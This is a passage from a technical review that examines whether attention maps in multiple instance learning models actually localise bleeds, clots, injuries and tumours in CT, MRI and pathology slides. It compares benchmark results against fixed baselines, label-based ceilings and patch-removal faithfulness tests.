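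In 2024, Castro-Macías and colleagues compared ten models on the same 1,150 scans, with five runs per model. Harvey and colleagues later found that one scan was in both the training and the test set. The table shows five of the models. SmTAP is SmAP with a transformer added, and CLAM is a variant of ABMIL with clustering layers.

| Model | Slice AUROC | Scan AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ABMIL | 0.806 ± 0.012 | 0.889 ± 0.005 |
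| SmAP | 0.798 ± 0.033 | 0.888 ± 0.005 |
| SmTAP | 0.767 ± 0.046 | 0.906 ± 0.007 |
| TransMIL | 0.732 ± 0.013 | 0.883 ± 0.008 |
| CLAM | 0.523 ± 0.069 | 0.674 ± 0.157 |

CLAM classified scans poorly and localised at about chance. Among the models that classified well, better classification did not mean better localisation. SmTAP had the highest scan AUROC of all ten models, but ABMIL ranked the slices better.

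ABMIL's 0.806 is well above 0.5 but below the 0.850 that the centred Gaussian scores on the full RSNA collection. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the test scans differ and Castro-Macías and colleagues do not specify whether slices from healthy scans counted towards their score. Attention nevertheless remained a common stand-in for slice labels. *Probabilistic smooth attention for deep multiple instance learning in medical imaging* (2025), for example, describes an instance's attention value as a proxy for estimating its label.

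### Head CT against a fixed curve

In their April 2026 benchmark, Harvey and colleagues used all 21,744 labelled head scans, of which 8,882 were positive. They randomly split patients into training, validation and test sets three times, in a ratio of 4:1:1, so each test set had about 1,480 positive scans. The ± values are standard deviations over the three splits.

| Attention map | Correctness | Localisation AUROC | AUPRC |
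|---|---|---|---|
| Centred Gaussian | 0.701 ± 0.011 | 0.850 ± 0.001 | 0.710 ± 0.007 |
| SmAP | 0.509 ± 0.010 | 0.831 ± 0.003 | 0.713 ± 0.007 |
| TransMIL | 0.435 ± 0.028 | 0.792 ± 0.031 | 0.659 ± 0.032 |
| ABMIL | 0.547 ± 0.087 | 0.736 ± 0.052 | 0.634 ± 0.049 |
| Uniform attention | 0.359 ± 0.009 | 0.500 ± 0.000 | 0.359 ± 0.009 |

All three learned maps are much better than uniform attention, so training on scan labels did direct attention towards the bleeding slices. But a baseline map made without using the scan does better on correctness and AUROC. Its narrow width explains part of its lead on correctness but doesn't inflate its AUROC, which is 0.114 higher than ABMIL's and 0.019 higher than SmAP's.

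SmAP's AUPRC is 0.003 higher than the baseline's, although Harvey and colleagues write that no learned method outperformed the baseline on any of the three measures. With standard deviations of 0.007, the difference is small enough to call a tie.

ABMIL has the highest correctness of the learned maps but the lowest AUROC. This could happen if it concentrates its attention on a few slices that often show blood but ranks the rest of the scan badly. Its results also vary the most between splits, which is a problem for a hospital that trains one model and has no slice labels to check it with.

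More training data did not obviously help ABMIL. It scored 0.736 here after training on about 14,500 scans, and 0.806 in the earlier study after training on at most 1,000. The encoders and training settings also differed, so the drop may have other causes. The order of SmAP and ABMIL also reversed between the two studies, so neither ranking seems reliable by itself.

Harvey and colleagues conclude that learned attention does not seem to find reliable signals in individual brain scans. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because an average over all positive scans can hide success on unusual ones. For example, the fixed curve is certain to miss a small bleed near the top of the skull, so a learned map that found it would be valuable even if its average score were lower. Harvey and colleagues did not score off-centre lesions separately, so we don't know whether learned attention finds them.

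### Chest and abdominal CT

A month later, Harvey and colleagues extended the comparison to two more RSNA collections, one of chest scans and one of abdominal scans. More than 80 thoracic radiologists annotated the chest scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in an artery of the lung. Radiologists experienced in abdominal trauma annotated the abdominal scans for traumatic injury to organs such as the liver, spleen, kidneys or bowel.

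| | Head | Chest | Abdomen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 21,744 | 7,279 | 4,711 |
| Positive scans | 8,882 | 2,211 | 365 |
| Slices | 752,803 | 1,790,594 | 1,500,653 |
| Slices per scan | 20–60 | 63–1,083 | 41–1,727 |
| Positive scans with a single run of positive slices | 93% | 65% | 83% |
| Median share of the scan in one run | 34% | 6% | 6% |

Lesions are harder to localise in the chest and abdominal scans because a typical lesion takes up about a seventeenth of the scan instead of a third. Chest scans also often have several separate runs of positive slices, and four scans have seven. The method was otherwise the same as before, with three random splits by patient and models chosen using only scan labels.

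| Attention map | Chest AUROC | Chest AUPRC | Abdomen AUROC | Abdomen AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred Gaussian | 0.780 ± 0.002 | 0.481 ± 0.008 | 0.573 ± 0.031 | 0.222 ± 0.038 |
| ABMIL | 0.558 ± 0.086 | 0.233 ± 0.059 | 0.526 ± 0.041 | 0.159 ± 0.027 |
| SmAP | 0.688 ± 0.043 | 0.344 ± 0.037 | 0.564 ± 0.012 | 0.167 ± 0.020 |
| TransMIL | 0.585 ± 0.077 | 0.258 ± 0.052 | 0.579 ± 0.003 | 0.191 ± 0.021 |
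| TransMIL with smoothing | 0.654 ± 0.035 | 0.309 ± 0.018 | 0.582 ± 0.043 | 0.195 ± 0.039 |
| Ceiling from slice labels | 0.871 ± 0.004 | 0.528 ± 0.004 | 0.717 ± 0.011 | 0.285 ± 0.030 |

On chest CT, no existing method reached 0.69, and the baseline scored 0.780. ABMIL averaged only 0.058 above chance, which is less than its standard deviation across splits. A radiologist who used ABMIL's map to choose which slices to open first would gain very little.

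The baseline may be underrated. Its curve has a standard deviation of one slice, so about 39 slices from the middle its weights become too small for double-precision arithmetic to distinguish from zero. The average chest scan has 246 slices, so most slices in a typical scan were tied at zero unless the code allowed for this. If they were, a rule that ranked every slice by its distance from the middle would probably have scored higher than 0.780.

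On abdominal CT, the baseline has no clear advantage, although Harvey and colleagues describe it as outperforming existing methods there too. Both versions of TransMIL had a slightly higher AUROC, while the baseline had a higher AUPRC. These differences are all within the noise, which is considerable because each test set contained only about 61 positive scans. More importantly, every map was close to chance. Injuries can occur in organs at different heights, so guessing the middle is often wrong, and the learned maps were no better.

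The ceiling for each type of scan is the score of a classifier trained on slice labels with the same frozen embeddings. On head CT the ceiling is 0.896, and SmAP covers 84% of the distance from chance to the ceiling, while ABMIL covers 60%. SmAP and ABMIL cover 51% and 16% of that distance on chest CT, and 29% and 12% on abdominal CT.

The baseline covers 88% of that distance on head CT, although it uses no information about the patient. Training with the correct label for every slice adds only 0.046 to its AUROC. Localisation AUROC on these head scans therefore mostly reflects how well a method predicts where bleeds usually occur, and leaves little room to show that it has found a particular patient's bleed.

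### Why max pooling scores below chance

Max pooling classified head CT scans fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.888, but its localisation AUROC was only 0.286, so its highest-ranked slices were usually not the bleeding ones. The explanation is the substitute map that Harvey and colleagues built for max pooling, which weights each slice by the share of embedding positions where it supplies the maximum.

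The map would be the same before and after training on the scan labels, because the encoder is frozen, max pooling has no parameters, and the calculation leaves out the classifier. The score of 0.286 therefore describes the encoder's embeddings, not what the model learned about bleeding.

The score is probably low because slices near the ends of a scan look unusual and produce extreme values in many positions, while bleeding tends to occur nearer the middle. Reversing the map, so that slices with the fewest maxima rank highest, would give an AUROC of 1 − 0.286 = 0.714. This is almost as good as ABMIL's 0.736 and requires no training. The effect is much weaker on chest and abdominal CT, where max pooling scored 0.461 and 0.453.

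### Good classification without good localisation

The models that localised worse than the fixed curve could still classify head scans well. The table gives the scan-level AUROCs that Harvey and colleagues report, including those for mean pooling.

| Pooling | Head | Chest | Abdomen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.920 ± 0.012 | 0.669 ± 0.018 | 0.625 ± 0.027 |
| ABMIL | 0.919 ± 0.009 | 0.664 ± 0.017 | 0.639 ± 0.044 |
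| SmAP | 0.925 ± 0.012 | 0.671 ± 0.023 | 0.648 ± 0.043 |
| TransMIL | 0.925 ± 0.014 | 0.663 ± 0.023 | 0.684 ± 0.047 |
| Ceiling from slice labels | 0.927 ± 0.012 | 0.700 ± 0.014 | 0.776 ± 0.033 |

The ceiling in this table estimates how well a model with perfect attention would perform. For each positive scan, Harvey and colleagues averaged the embeddings of only the slices that experts had marked as positive, then trained a linear classifier on the averages. No real MIL model could do this, because it requires slice labels even for the test scans.

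Healthy scans have no positive slices to average. Harvey and colleagues first averaged all the slices in each healthy scan, but slices at the ends of a scan are darker, so the classifier could use darkness as a shortcut to recognise healthy scans. They instead took the pattern of positive slices from a randomly chosen positive scan, stretched it to the healthy scan's length and averaged the healthy scan's slices in the same places. The shortcut also confirms that the embeddings carry information about a slice's position.

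On head CT, mean pooling is within 0.007 of the ceiling, so a model that gave all of its attention to the slices experts marked would classify scans hardly any better than one that weighted all slices equally. A new ABMIL model usually starts with nearly equal attention weights, which makes it close to mean pooling, and that already works. Because training rewards only correct scan predictions, there is little to gain from finding the right slices.

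How much a model should gain depends on how much of the scan the lesion covers. Suppose blood raises one feature by $\delta$ in a fraction $f$ of a scan's $K$ slices, and the feature varies independently between slices with standard deviation $\sigma$. Mean pooling dilutes the signal to $f\delta$ but reduces the noise to $\sigma/\sqrt{K}$. Perfect attention keeps the full signal $\delta$ but averages over only $fK$ slices, which leaves noise of $\sigma/\sqrt{fK}$. The ratio of the two signal-to-noise ratios is

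$$\frac{\delta \sqrt{fK}/\sigma}{f\,\delta \sqrt{K}/\sigma} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{f}} .$$

If the signal is in every slice, $f = 1$ and attention gains nothing. For the median lesion in the head scans, $f = 0.34$ and the ratio is 1.7. For the chest and abdominal scans, $f$ is about 0.06 and the ratio is about 4. (The gain is larger, up to $1/f$, if most of the noise is variation between patients that affects all of a patient's slices equally.)

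The real gain on head CT is much smaller than this. Under the formula's assumptions, a factor of 1.7 would raise mean pooling's 0.920 to about 0.99, above the measured ceiling of 0.927. One possible reason is that the scans the model gets wrong contain bleeds that barely show up in the frozen embeddings, so focusing on the right slices doesn't help. Another is that mean pooling also benefits from evidence in slices without visible blood, such as swelling or signs of injury. In that case, the model would be relying on slices that the experts marked as negative, and an attention map that highlighted only the bleeding slices would leave out some of the evidence it used.

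On chest CT, perfect attention would raise the AUROC only from 0.669 to 0.700. Mean pooling is far from accurate here, so the small gain must have a different explanation. The embeddings seem to contain little information about clots, even in the slices where experts saw one. A model that can barely tell whether a patient has a clot has little chance of learning which slices show it.

This makes the localisation ceiling of 0.871 on chest CT look surprisingly high, probably because the slice classifier mostly learned at which levels of the chest clots tend to appear. Learning this can't raise the scan-level ceiling, which averages over similar regions in positive and healthy scans. Position may not explain the whole difference, since comparing slices within one patient is also easier than comparing patients.

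The ceiling of 0.776 on abdominal scans suggests a larger gain from good attention, but Harvey and colleagues suspect this ceiling is too high. In 6.6% of these scans, one or more organs are not fully visible. Applying a pattern of positive slices from an incomplete scan to a complete one could create another shortcut.

### Small lesions in brain MRI

Harvey and colleagues tentatively suggest that mean pooling does worse when the evidence is confined to a small area. Their brain MRI scans, from a health system in southern California, were labeled for covert brain infarction and white matter disease. Covert brain infarction is a small stroke without outward symptoms, and the most common kind often leaves a lesion less than 1 cm across. White matter disease typically affects particular regions on both sides of the brain and is often visible in several slices.

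The results on 10,000 patients only partly fit the idea that attention should help more when lesions are smaller. For white matter disease, the three attention models had scan-level AUROCs of 0.713 to 0.715, compared with 0.689 for mean pooling. For covert infarction, which has smaller lesions, the AUROCs were 0.666 for mean pooling, 0.669 for SmAP, 0.647 for ABMIL and 0.637 for TransMIL. All of these differences are comparable to or smaller than the standard deviations, which range from 0.017 to 0.056.

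Attention did not help with infarcts, plausibly for two reasons. First, finding the right slices matters more when a lesion is small, but it is also harder. Only 474 of the 10,000 patients had an infarct, and each scan had 179 slices. Second, software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and Harvey and colleagues note that its errors might explain the results. The experiment cannot show whether attention found the lesions, because these MRI collections have no slice labels.

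### Would a different encoder change the result?

Both of the 2026 comparisons with the fixed curve come from one research group at Tufts University. The second study extends the first to other parts of the body but reports the same head CT scores for existing methods, so it is not an independent replication. Both studies score attention using an encoder trained on everyday photographs and never adapted to CT.

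A medical encoder can perform worse than a general one. Harvey and colleagues used MedSAM, which other researchers had adapted for outlining structures in medical images, to classify Alzheimer's disease from MRI. With all five pooling methods, it had a lower AUROC than a ConvNeXt encoder trained on ImageNet. Whether mean pooling or ABMIL scored higher depended on the encoder. Mean pooling scored 0.801 and ABMIL 0.783 with the vision transformer, while they scored 0.788 and 0.801 with ConvNeXt. These differences are within the noise, and the test covered only classification.

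Training the encoder on the scans might matter more. Wu and colleagues did this with their 1,150 scans and got a scan-level AUROC of 0.829 with attention and 0.801 with mean pooling. This is only weak evidence that attention is more useful when the encoder can adapt, because the test set had just 72 positive scans.

The best evidence on trained encoders comes from Teneggi, Yi and Sulam (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Learning Significantly Reduces the Number of Labels Required*. They trained two models on the RSNA head scans, using the same kind of encoder and classifier. One learned from about 602,000 slice labels, and the other, an attention model, learned from about 17,000 scan labels. Their scan-level AUROCs on the validation scans were nearly identical, at 0.961 and 0.960. On CT-ICH, an external collection of 75 scans, the attention model scored higher, with 0.954 against 0.924.

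An AUROC of 0.960 is well above the 0.927 that Harvey and colleagues estimated for perfect attention over frozen embeddings. The two studies used different splits of the data, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the frozen encoder misses some visible signs of bleeding. The upper limit of 0.927 applies only to models that use that encoder.

Teneggi and colleagues then tested whether the attention model could find the bleeding slices. They selected every slice that received at least as much attention as it would under an even split, and grouped consecutive selected slices into runs. The attention model found about as many bleeds as the model trained on slice labels, whatever the length of the bleed, though both had more trouble with short bleeds.

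This result is more encouraging than the Tufts results, but the test was more lenient. A bleed counted as found if the most attended slice in a selected run of slices fell anywhere inside the bleed. Always choosing the middle slice of the scan would succeed in roughly 70% of positive RSNA scans, and Teneggi and colleagues did not include that baseline. They also used slice labels to set the minimum run length separately for each method, which a hospital without slice labels could not do.

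With up to about 10,000 labels, a model trained on slice labels was better at finding bleeds than an attention model trained on the same number of scan labels. With more labels, the attention model was better. Each scan label covers about 35 slices, so the attention model was trained on far more images per label. If scan labels are easy to get, a large archive of them could replace slice labels, but a few hundred or a few thousand may not be enough.

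Teneggi and colleagues found about as many bleeds when they selected slices by Shapley value instead of attention. They calculated these values by removing slices from the scan and recomputing the prediction, so a slice with a high value affects the model's output. The result is some evidence that their model relied on slices that show bleeding. It does not show that attention and Shapley values agree within each scan, because two methods can find a similar number of bleeds while ranking the slices differently.

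## Results on pathology slides with outlined tumours

Bleeds on head CT tend to lie near the middle slice, so guessing that slice is hard to beat. But the tissue on a pathology slide can lie anywhere on the glass and at any angle, so a fixed curve over the slide would give almost no information about where the tumour is.

The usual test set is CAMELYON16, a collection of 400 slides of lymph nodes from women with breast cancer. The task is to detect cancer that has spread to the node. Pathologists outlined the tumours, so researchers can label each patch by whether it overlaps an outline. In *DTFD-MIL*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2022) cut 3.7 million patches from these slides and noted that the tumour fills only a small part of the tissue in most positive slides.

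By the $1/\sqrt{f}$ formula, perfect attention improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 10 for a tumour that fills 1% of the tissue, and by 1.7 for a typical head bleed. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on CAMELYON16, averaging the patch predictions equally gave a slide AUROC of 0.528, barely above chance, while ABMIL reached 0.854. On lung cancer slides, where the tumours are much larger, equal averaging reached 0.901 and ABMIL 0.941. On head CT, mean pooling was as accurate as ABMIL. Training should therefore favour attention to the lesion more strongly on CAMELYON16 than on head CT.

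### Ten models on CAMELYON16

Castro-Macías and colleagues ran their 2024 comparison of ten models on CAMELYON16 as well as head CT, again with five runs per model. They used an encoder that other researchers had trained on pathology patches. Of the models new to this comparison, DSMIL weights each patch by its similarity to the most suspicious patch, and DTFD-MIL trains on random subsets of a slide's patches. CAMIL and GTP combine a transformer with information from neighbouring patches.

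| Model | Patch AUROC | Patch F1 | Slide AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmAP | 0.960 ± 0.007 | 0.840 ± 0.053 | 0.976 |
| DTFD-MIL | 0.884 ± 0.002 | 0.742 ± 0.040 | 0.983 |
| CLAM | 0.849 ± 0.044 | 0.821 ± 0.046 | 0.960 |
| ABMIL | 0.819 ± 0.074 | 0.766 ± 0.060 | 0.956 |
| SmTAP | 0.789 ± 0.008 | 0.600 ± 0.067 | 0.976 |
| TransMIL | 0.781 ± 0.024 | 0.127 ± 0.078 | 0.973 |
| DSMIL | 0.760 ± 0.070 | 0.654 ± 0.183 | 0.947 |
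| CAMIL | 0.742 ± 0.028 | 0.479 ± 0.175 | 0.984 |
| GTP | 0.442 ± 0.091 | 0.037 ± 0.036 | 0.748 |

(Another table in the same paper gives DTFD-MIL a patch AUROC of 0.984, which would put it first, but the paper's own rankings fit 0.884.)

As on CT, a model that classified well did not necessarily localise well. CAMIL had the highest slide AUROC but ranked patches worse than ABMIL did. Castro-Macías and colleagues point to CAMIL's design, in which information from neighbouring patches reaches the slide prediction but not the attention values.

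They also plotted how much attention each model gave to tumour patches and to normal patches. Ideally, normal patches would sit at the low end of the histogram and tumour patches at the high end. The smoothed models, SmAP and SmTAP, came closest in their reading, although SmTAP's scores are lower than ABMIL's, so it stands out only among the transformer models. The others failed in different ways:

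- TransMIL and GTP gave low attention to tumour and normal patches alike.
- CAMIL gave tumour patches high attention, but it gave normal patches medium to high attention too.
- CLAM and DSMIL gave normal patches low attention but spread the tumour patches out, almost evenly over the whole range in CLAM's case and in a bell shape in DSMIL's.

A pathologist could trust the bright areas of a CLAM map, but some of the tumour would be in the dark areas. On a CAMIL map, much of the bright area would be normal tissue.

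Castro-Macías and colleagues do not describe ABMIL's histogram, but its scores suggest that it resembles CLAM's. Suppose a model ranks 62% of the tumour patches above every normal patch and scatters the other 38% at random among the normal ones. Its AUROC would be 0.62 + 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.81. A threshold just below the top group would give perfect precision and a recall of 0.62, for an F1 of 0.77. ABMIL's measured AUROC is 0.819 and its F1 is 0.766. The same calculation with 70% gives an AUROC of 0.85 and an F1 of 0.82, which match CLAM's scores.

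TransMIL's AUROC is only 0.04 below ABMIL's, but its F1 is one-sixth of ABMIL's. If 1% of patches are tumour, and the attention scores of tumour and normal patches follow two bell curves of equal width, the highest F1 possible with an AUROC of 0.78 is about 0.11. TransMIL may therefore rank tumour patches somewhat above normal ones on average without clearly picking out any of them.

### A better encoder can give a worse map

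Castro-Macías and colleagues repeated the comparison with other encoders. The table compares two encoders with the same architecture, one trained on ImageNet photographs and the other on pathology patches.

| Model | Patch AUROC, photographs | Patch AUROC, pathology | Slide AUROC, photographs | Slide AUROC, pathology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABMIL | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| SmAP | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
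| CLAM | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| DTFD-MIL | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| TransMIL | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| CAMIL | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

The pathology encoder made every model much better at classifying slides, but it made three of the six worse at ranking patches. CAMIL had the best patch AUROC with one encoder and the worst with the other. SmAP's lead also depends on the pathology encoder, so the 2024 ranking of attention methods does not hold across encoders.

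CAMIL found tumour patches well but classified slides poorly, possibly because large tumours contain most of the tumour patches. If the patch score pools all slides, a model that finds only the large tumours can do well on it, whereas a tiny metastasis counts as much as a large one in the slide score. Patch AUROC might have dropped with the better encoder because the gradient on the attention weights shrinks once a model classifies its training slides confidently. Nobody has tested either explanation on these models.

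The wide differences between models may be specific to slides like these. On PANDA, a set of 10,503 prostate biopsies with about 105 patches each, all ten models had patch AUROCs between 0.727 and 0.799.

### Scores since 2024

The same group's 2025 paper, *Probabilistic smooth attention for deep multiple instance learning in medical imaging*, went back to judging localisation by eye. It shows maps for three positive bags from each dataset and reports no patch-level scores. In one CAMELYON16 slide, none of the methods found the whole tumour. The new method estimates an uncertainty for each attention value, and it marked its errors on that slide as uncertain. This would be useful if it did the same across the test set. The paper concludes that its method does not solve the localisation problems of attention-based models.

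Li and Su (2026), in *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning*, report scores for CAMELYON16. They used UNI, a newer pathology encoder, and counted a patch as positive if at least 1% of it overlapped an outlined tumour. Their first measure, Dice, is the overlap between the highlighted patches and the tumour patches, and equals F1 for a single map. For the second, FROC, they treat each connected bright area as one suspected lesion, count it as correct if its brightest patch falls inside a tumour, and measure sensitivity at several fixed rates of false alarms per slide.

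| Model | Dice | FROC |
|---|---|---|
| ResTopoMIL | 0.624 | 0.548 |
| MHIM-MIL | 0.548 | 0.482 |
| DTFD-MIL | 0.525 | 0.471 |
| CLAM | 0.459 | 0.426 |
| ABMIL | 0.412 | 0.395 |
| DSMIL | 0.259 | 0.451 |
| TransMIL | 0.103 | 0.487 |

TransMIL's Dice of 0.103 is close to its F1 of 0.127 in the 2024 study, so two groups with different encoders found the same failure. Li and Su rescaled the attention within each slide, and therefore uniformly low values cannot fully explain the low Dice. Yet TransMIL has the second-best FROC. Its brightest patches often fall inside a tumour, but the map covers little of the surrounding tumour. It might help a pathologist decide where to look first, but it would be useless for measuring the tumour.

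TransMIL also had a specificity of 0.999, meaning it left 99.9% of normal patches dark. That figure is not very informative when tumours are small, because a blank map would have a specificity of 1.

ABMIL's Dice is far below its 2024 F1 of 0.766. The two studies differ in encoder, patch size and labelling rule, and probably also in whether they score each slide separately. Li and Su don't report how much these scores vary across repeated runs, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better.

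The winner, ResTopoMIL, is Li and Su's own model. The part of it that produces the map mixes each patch with its neighbours, averages all patches equally and applies a linear classifier. Li and Su score each patch by its value under that classifier, called $v_j$ earlier, but use attention to score patches in most of the other models. The comparison therefore changes both the model and the scoring method, and some of ResTopoMIL's lead may come from the scoring method.

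### The missing baseline

None of these CAMELYON16 comparisons includes a simple baseline, such as a map of tissue or cell density, or trains a classifier on patch labels to estimate the highest achievable score. An AUROC of 0.5 is a fairer baseline here than on head CT, because a patch's position is a weak predictor of whether it contains tumour. ABMIL's 0.819 is therefore better evidence that attention responds to the lesion than a similar score on head CT would be.

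It is still unclear what the attention responds to. Tumour tissue differs from normal lymph node in colour, texture and the size of its nuclei, so a model could score well by attending to any patch that looks unlike the rest of the node. A simple map might also score well. Average nuclear size in each patch might be a stronger baseline than cell density, because a healthy lymph node is itself packed with small, dark immune cells. A map that only separates tissue from blank background could score well in a study that kept the blank patches, but not once the software has removed them.

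The right baseline also depends on the slides. Afonso, Bhawsar and colleagues (2024) report in *Finding Regions of Interest in Whole Slide Images Using Multiple Instance Learning* that the breast cancer slides in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection, are always at least 90% tumour. On such slides, almost any highlighted patch lies in the tumour.

### Attention against contribution in the same model

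Zhang and colleagues argued in 2022 that attention is not a rigorous measure of which patches are positive, and derived an alternative measure from the same ABMIL model. They started from Grad-CAM, a method for image classifiers that average their features over all locations before classifying. Grad-CAM multiplies the features at each location by the average gradient of the class score to show how strongly that location supports the class.

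ABMIL fits this form if each embedding absorbs its attention weight:

$$z = \sum_k a_k h_k = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \hat h_k, \qquad \hat h_k = K a_k h_k .$$

With a linear classifier, Grad-CAM's strength for patch $k$ equals $a_k v_k$, the same contribution as in the weight-times-value formula. Zhang and colleagues compute it for the tumour and normal classes, apply a softmax to the two numbers, and call the result the patch's probability of being tumour.

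The sign of a patch's contribution is informative, but its "probability" is not calibrated. A patch with almost no attention has a strength near zero for both classes, so its probability is about 0.5 even if it is obviously normal. A patch with strong tumour features, say a difference of 10 between its values for the two classes, gets only 0.525 if its attention weight is 0.01. In a large tumour that shares the attention among hundreds of patches, every patch would end up near 0.5.

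Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of heatmap on regions from five CAMELYON16 slides. The derived maps followed the tumour outlines more closely. In the tumour-free slides, the attention maps always had strong false hot regions, and the derived maps marked most of these as negative. This is expected from the algebra, because only the derived score can be positive or negative.

Five hand-picked regions without patch-level scores are not enough to measure the improvement. Zhang and colleagues also drew the maps in a way that favoured the derived ones. They left out patches with probabilities around 0.5, which removed most of the uninformative background from the derived maps but not from the attention maps.

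DTFD-MIL picks patches from each random subset of a slide and passes them to a second model. In another experiment, on CAMELYON16, picking the patch with the highest attention gave a slide AUROC of 0.945, compared with 0.907 for the patch with the highest tumour probability. The most attended patch can be strong evidence for or against tumour, which is useful to the second classifier but makes an attention map confusing if readers take it to show tumour.

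### What a pathologist's review can establish

In many studies the tumours are not outlined, so pathologists judge whether the heatmaps make sense. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging deep learning for prognostic stratification of hepatocellular carcinoma using histopathological images*, trained CLAM to predict whether patients with liver cancer would die. Two pathologists, who did not know the patients' outcomes or the model's predictions, independently judged whether the high-attention regions matched relevant features such as dense tumour cells, dead tissue or invasion of the surrounding tissue. They settled disagreements by discussion. The review was qualitative, with no scores.

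Hiding the outcomes stopped the pathologists from fitting their reading to whether the patient had died. But they still knew which regions the model had highlighted, and the list of relevant features was broad enough to cover much of a typical tumour slide, so confirmation bias could easily have influenced their reading. A stricter test would mix high-attention and low-attention patches, hide which were which, and count how often the pathologists found each feature in the two groups.

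The colouring can also exaggerate small differences in attention. Wu and colleagues converted attention to percentile ranks, so a tenth of the patches on every slide fall in the top tenth of the colour scale, even if the model weighted all patches almost equally.

A review like this can catch gross errors, such as attention on pen marks or folded tissue, and it can suggest features worth studying. It cannot show how the model used the highlighted tissue, and it can show how much relevant tissue the map missed only if the pathologists also examine the dark areas. Wu and colleagues describe the most attended patches as contributing most to the prediction, but their examples do not show how those patches affected it. The high-attention patches from a patient who survived contained dividing cells and dead tissue, which usually suggest an aggressive tumour. Those from a patient who died contained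 immune cells, which often suggest a better outlook. The model may have counted these patches against its final prediction, or it may have learned the associations backwards, and a pathologist would recognise the tissue as relevant either way.

Pathologists may also think a model uses patterns that have little effect on its predictions. Li and Su shuffled the positions of the patches in prostate biopsies, where the grade depends on how the glands form, and TransMIL's slide AUROC fell only from 0.929 to 0.927. Its predictions hardly depended on where the patches were, but a pathologist who saw a cluster of malformed glands highlighted on its attention map might reasonably assume that the model had used their arrangement.

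## Experiments that remove instances and watch the prediction

Label agreement measures how well an attention map matches the patient's disease. Researchers can test what the model relied on by removing instances from the bag, rerunning the model and seeing how much the prediction changes.

### Why removal needs no labels

The test compares two outputs of the same model, so nobody has to mark where the disease is. Researchers can use it even for targets that no expert could outline, such as a gene mutation. It also gives the correct result when a model uses a shortcut. If a model relies on the surgical drain to detect bleeding, a map that highlights the drain scores well because removing those instances changes the prediction.

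Ordinary image classifiers need a complete rectangle of pixels, so a researcher has to paint over the part of the picture being removed, and the paint itself may affect the prediction. A MIL model accepts bags of different sizes, so the researcher can leave out a patch. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that the reduced bag therefore still resembles the model's usual inputs. Their training procedure partly supports this, since they trained their models on random samples of 2,048 patches per slide and then used them to make predictions from whole slides. But removing the most important patches first changes the mix of tissue, which random sampling roughly preserves.

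### Patch flipping step by step

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues call their version of the test patch flipping. For one slide and one way of scoring patches, it works as follows:

1. Score every patch, for example by its attention weight.
2. Sort the patches by score and split them into 100 groups. On a slide with 8,800 patches, each group has 88.
3. Remove the groups one by one, starting with the highest scores, and record the model's output each time. The last removal leaves an empty bag, so the model gets an array of zeros.
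4. Start again from the full bag and remove the groups in the opposite order.
5. Take the area under each curve and subtract the highest-first area from the lowest-first area.

The symmetric relevance gain compares the model's output when the top-ranked patches are removed first with its output when the bottom-ranked patches are removed first. If the ranking is faithful, removing the top patches first lowers the output quickly and removing the bottom patches first keeps it high, so the gain is large. A random ranking has an average gain of zero because any order and its reverse are equally likely.

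The slices in the earlier bag have values (4, −1, 0) and attention weights (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), which give a score of 0.3. Each slice is its own group in this example. Slice 2 has the most attention, followed by slice 3 and then slice 1.

| Slices removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most attended first (2, 3, 1) | 0.30 | 1.60 | 4.00 | 0 |
| Least attended first (1, 3, 2) | 0.30 | −0.63 | −1.00 | 0 |

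The area is the sum of the outputs divided by the number of groups, which gives 1.97 for the first row and −0.44 for the second. The gain is −0.44 − 1.97 = −2.41, so attention does worse than a random order. Ranking the slices by contribution (weight times value) gives the order 1, 3, 2, which is the exact reverse of the attention order, so its gain is +2.41.

The score for "no bleeding" is the same number with the opposite sign, so explaining that score instead turns both curves upside down. The attention weights stay the same, so attention's gain becomes +2.41. The contributions change sign, so their order reverses and their gain is still +2.41. The same attention map is therefore the worst possible ranking for "bleeding" and the best possible for "no bleeding".

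### Attention against five other methods

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues ran patch flipping on ten pathology tasks. Four were classification tasks: tumour detection on CAMELYON16, lung cancer subtypes, HPV infection and mutation of the gene TP53. Two were regression tasks, predicting the activity of the gene AURKA and a score for HRD, a DNA repair defect. The other four were predicting survival with breast, kidney, brain or colorectal cancer.

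They combined two pathology encoders, UNI2 and Virchow2, with three architectures: ABMIL, a TransMIL-style transformer, and MambaMIL, which passes the patches through a sequence model before attention pooling. This made 60 settings. In each, they compared six scoring methods and a random order on every test slide, and ranked the seven from 1 (best) to 7.

| Method | Score of a patch | Mean rank |
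|---|---|---|
| Single | Output for a bag that contains only this patch | 1.8 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | Share of the output traced back to the patch | 2.1 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradient averaged as the embeddings grow from zero, times the embedding | 2.8 |
| Gradient × input, attention, squared gradients | Simple gradient scores, or the attention weight | 4.4 to 5.9 |

Attention usually performed about as well as the random order and the two simple gradient methods, and much worse than the top three methods. In an ABMIL model that predicted HRD and a transformer that predicted kidney cancer survival, the attention maps for many slides were no more faithful than random.

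Attention did better in classification. It did not differ significantly from integrated gradients in one ABMIL setting and one MambaMIL setting, both on CAMELYON16. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues suggest that simple explanations may be good enough for simpler tasks and models.

The direction of the evidence is probably another reason. In tumour detection, the patches that stand out mostly count towards "tumour". In the HRD task, the output is the predicted distance above or below a clinical cut-off of 42. If a patient is far below the cut-off, the most attended patches may pull the score down. Removing them first then raises the output, and attention gets a negative gain, as in the three-slice bag. These gains partly cancel when averaged over patients with high and low scores, so attention looks random. This is a defect in an explanation, but highly attended patches may still affect the output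 more than other patches do.

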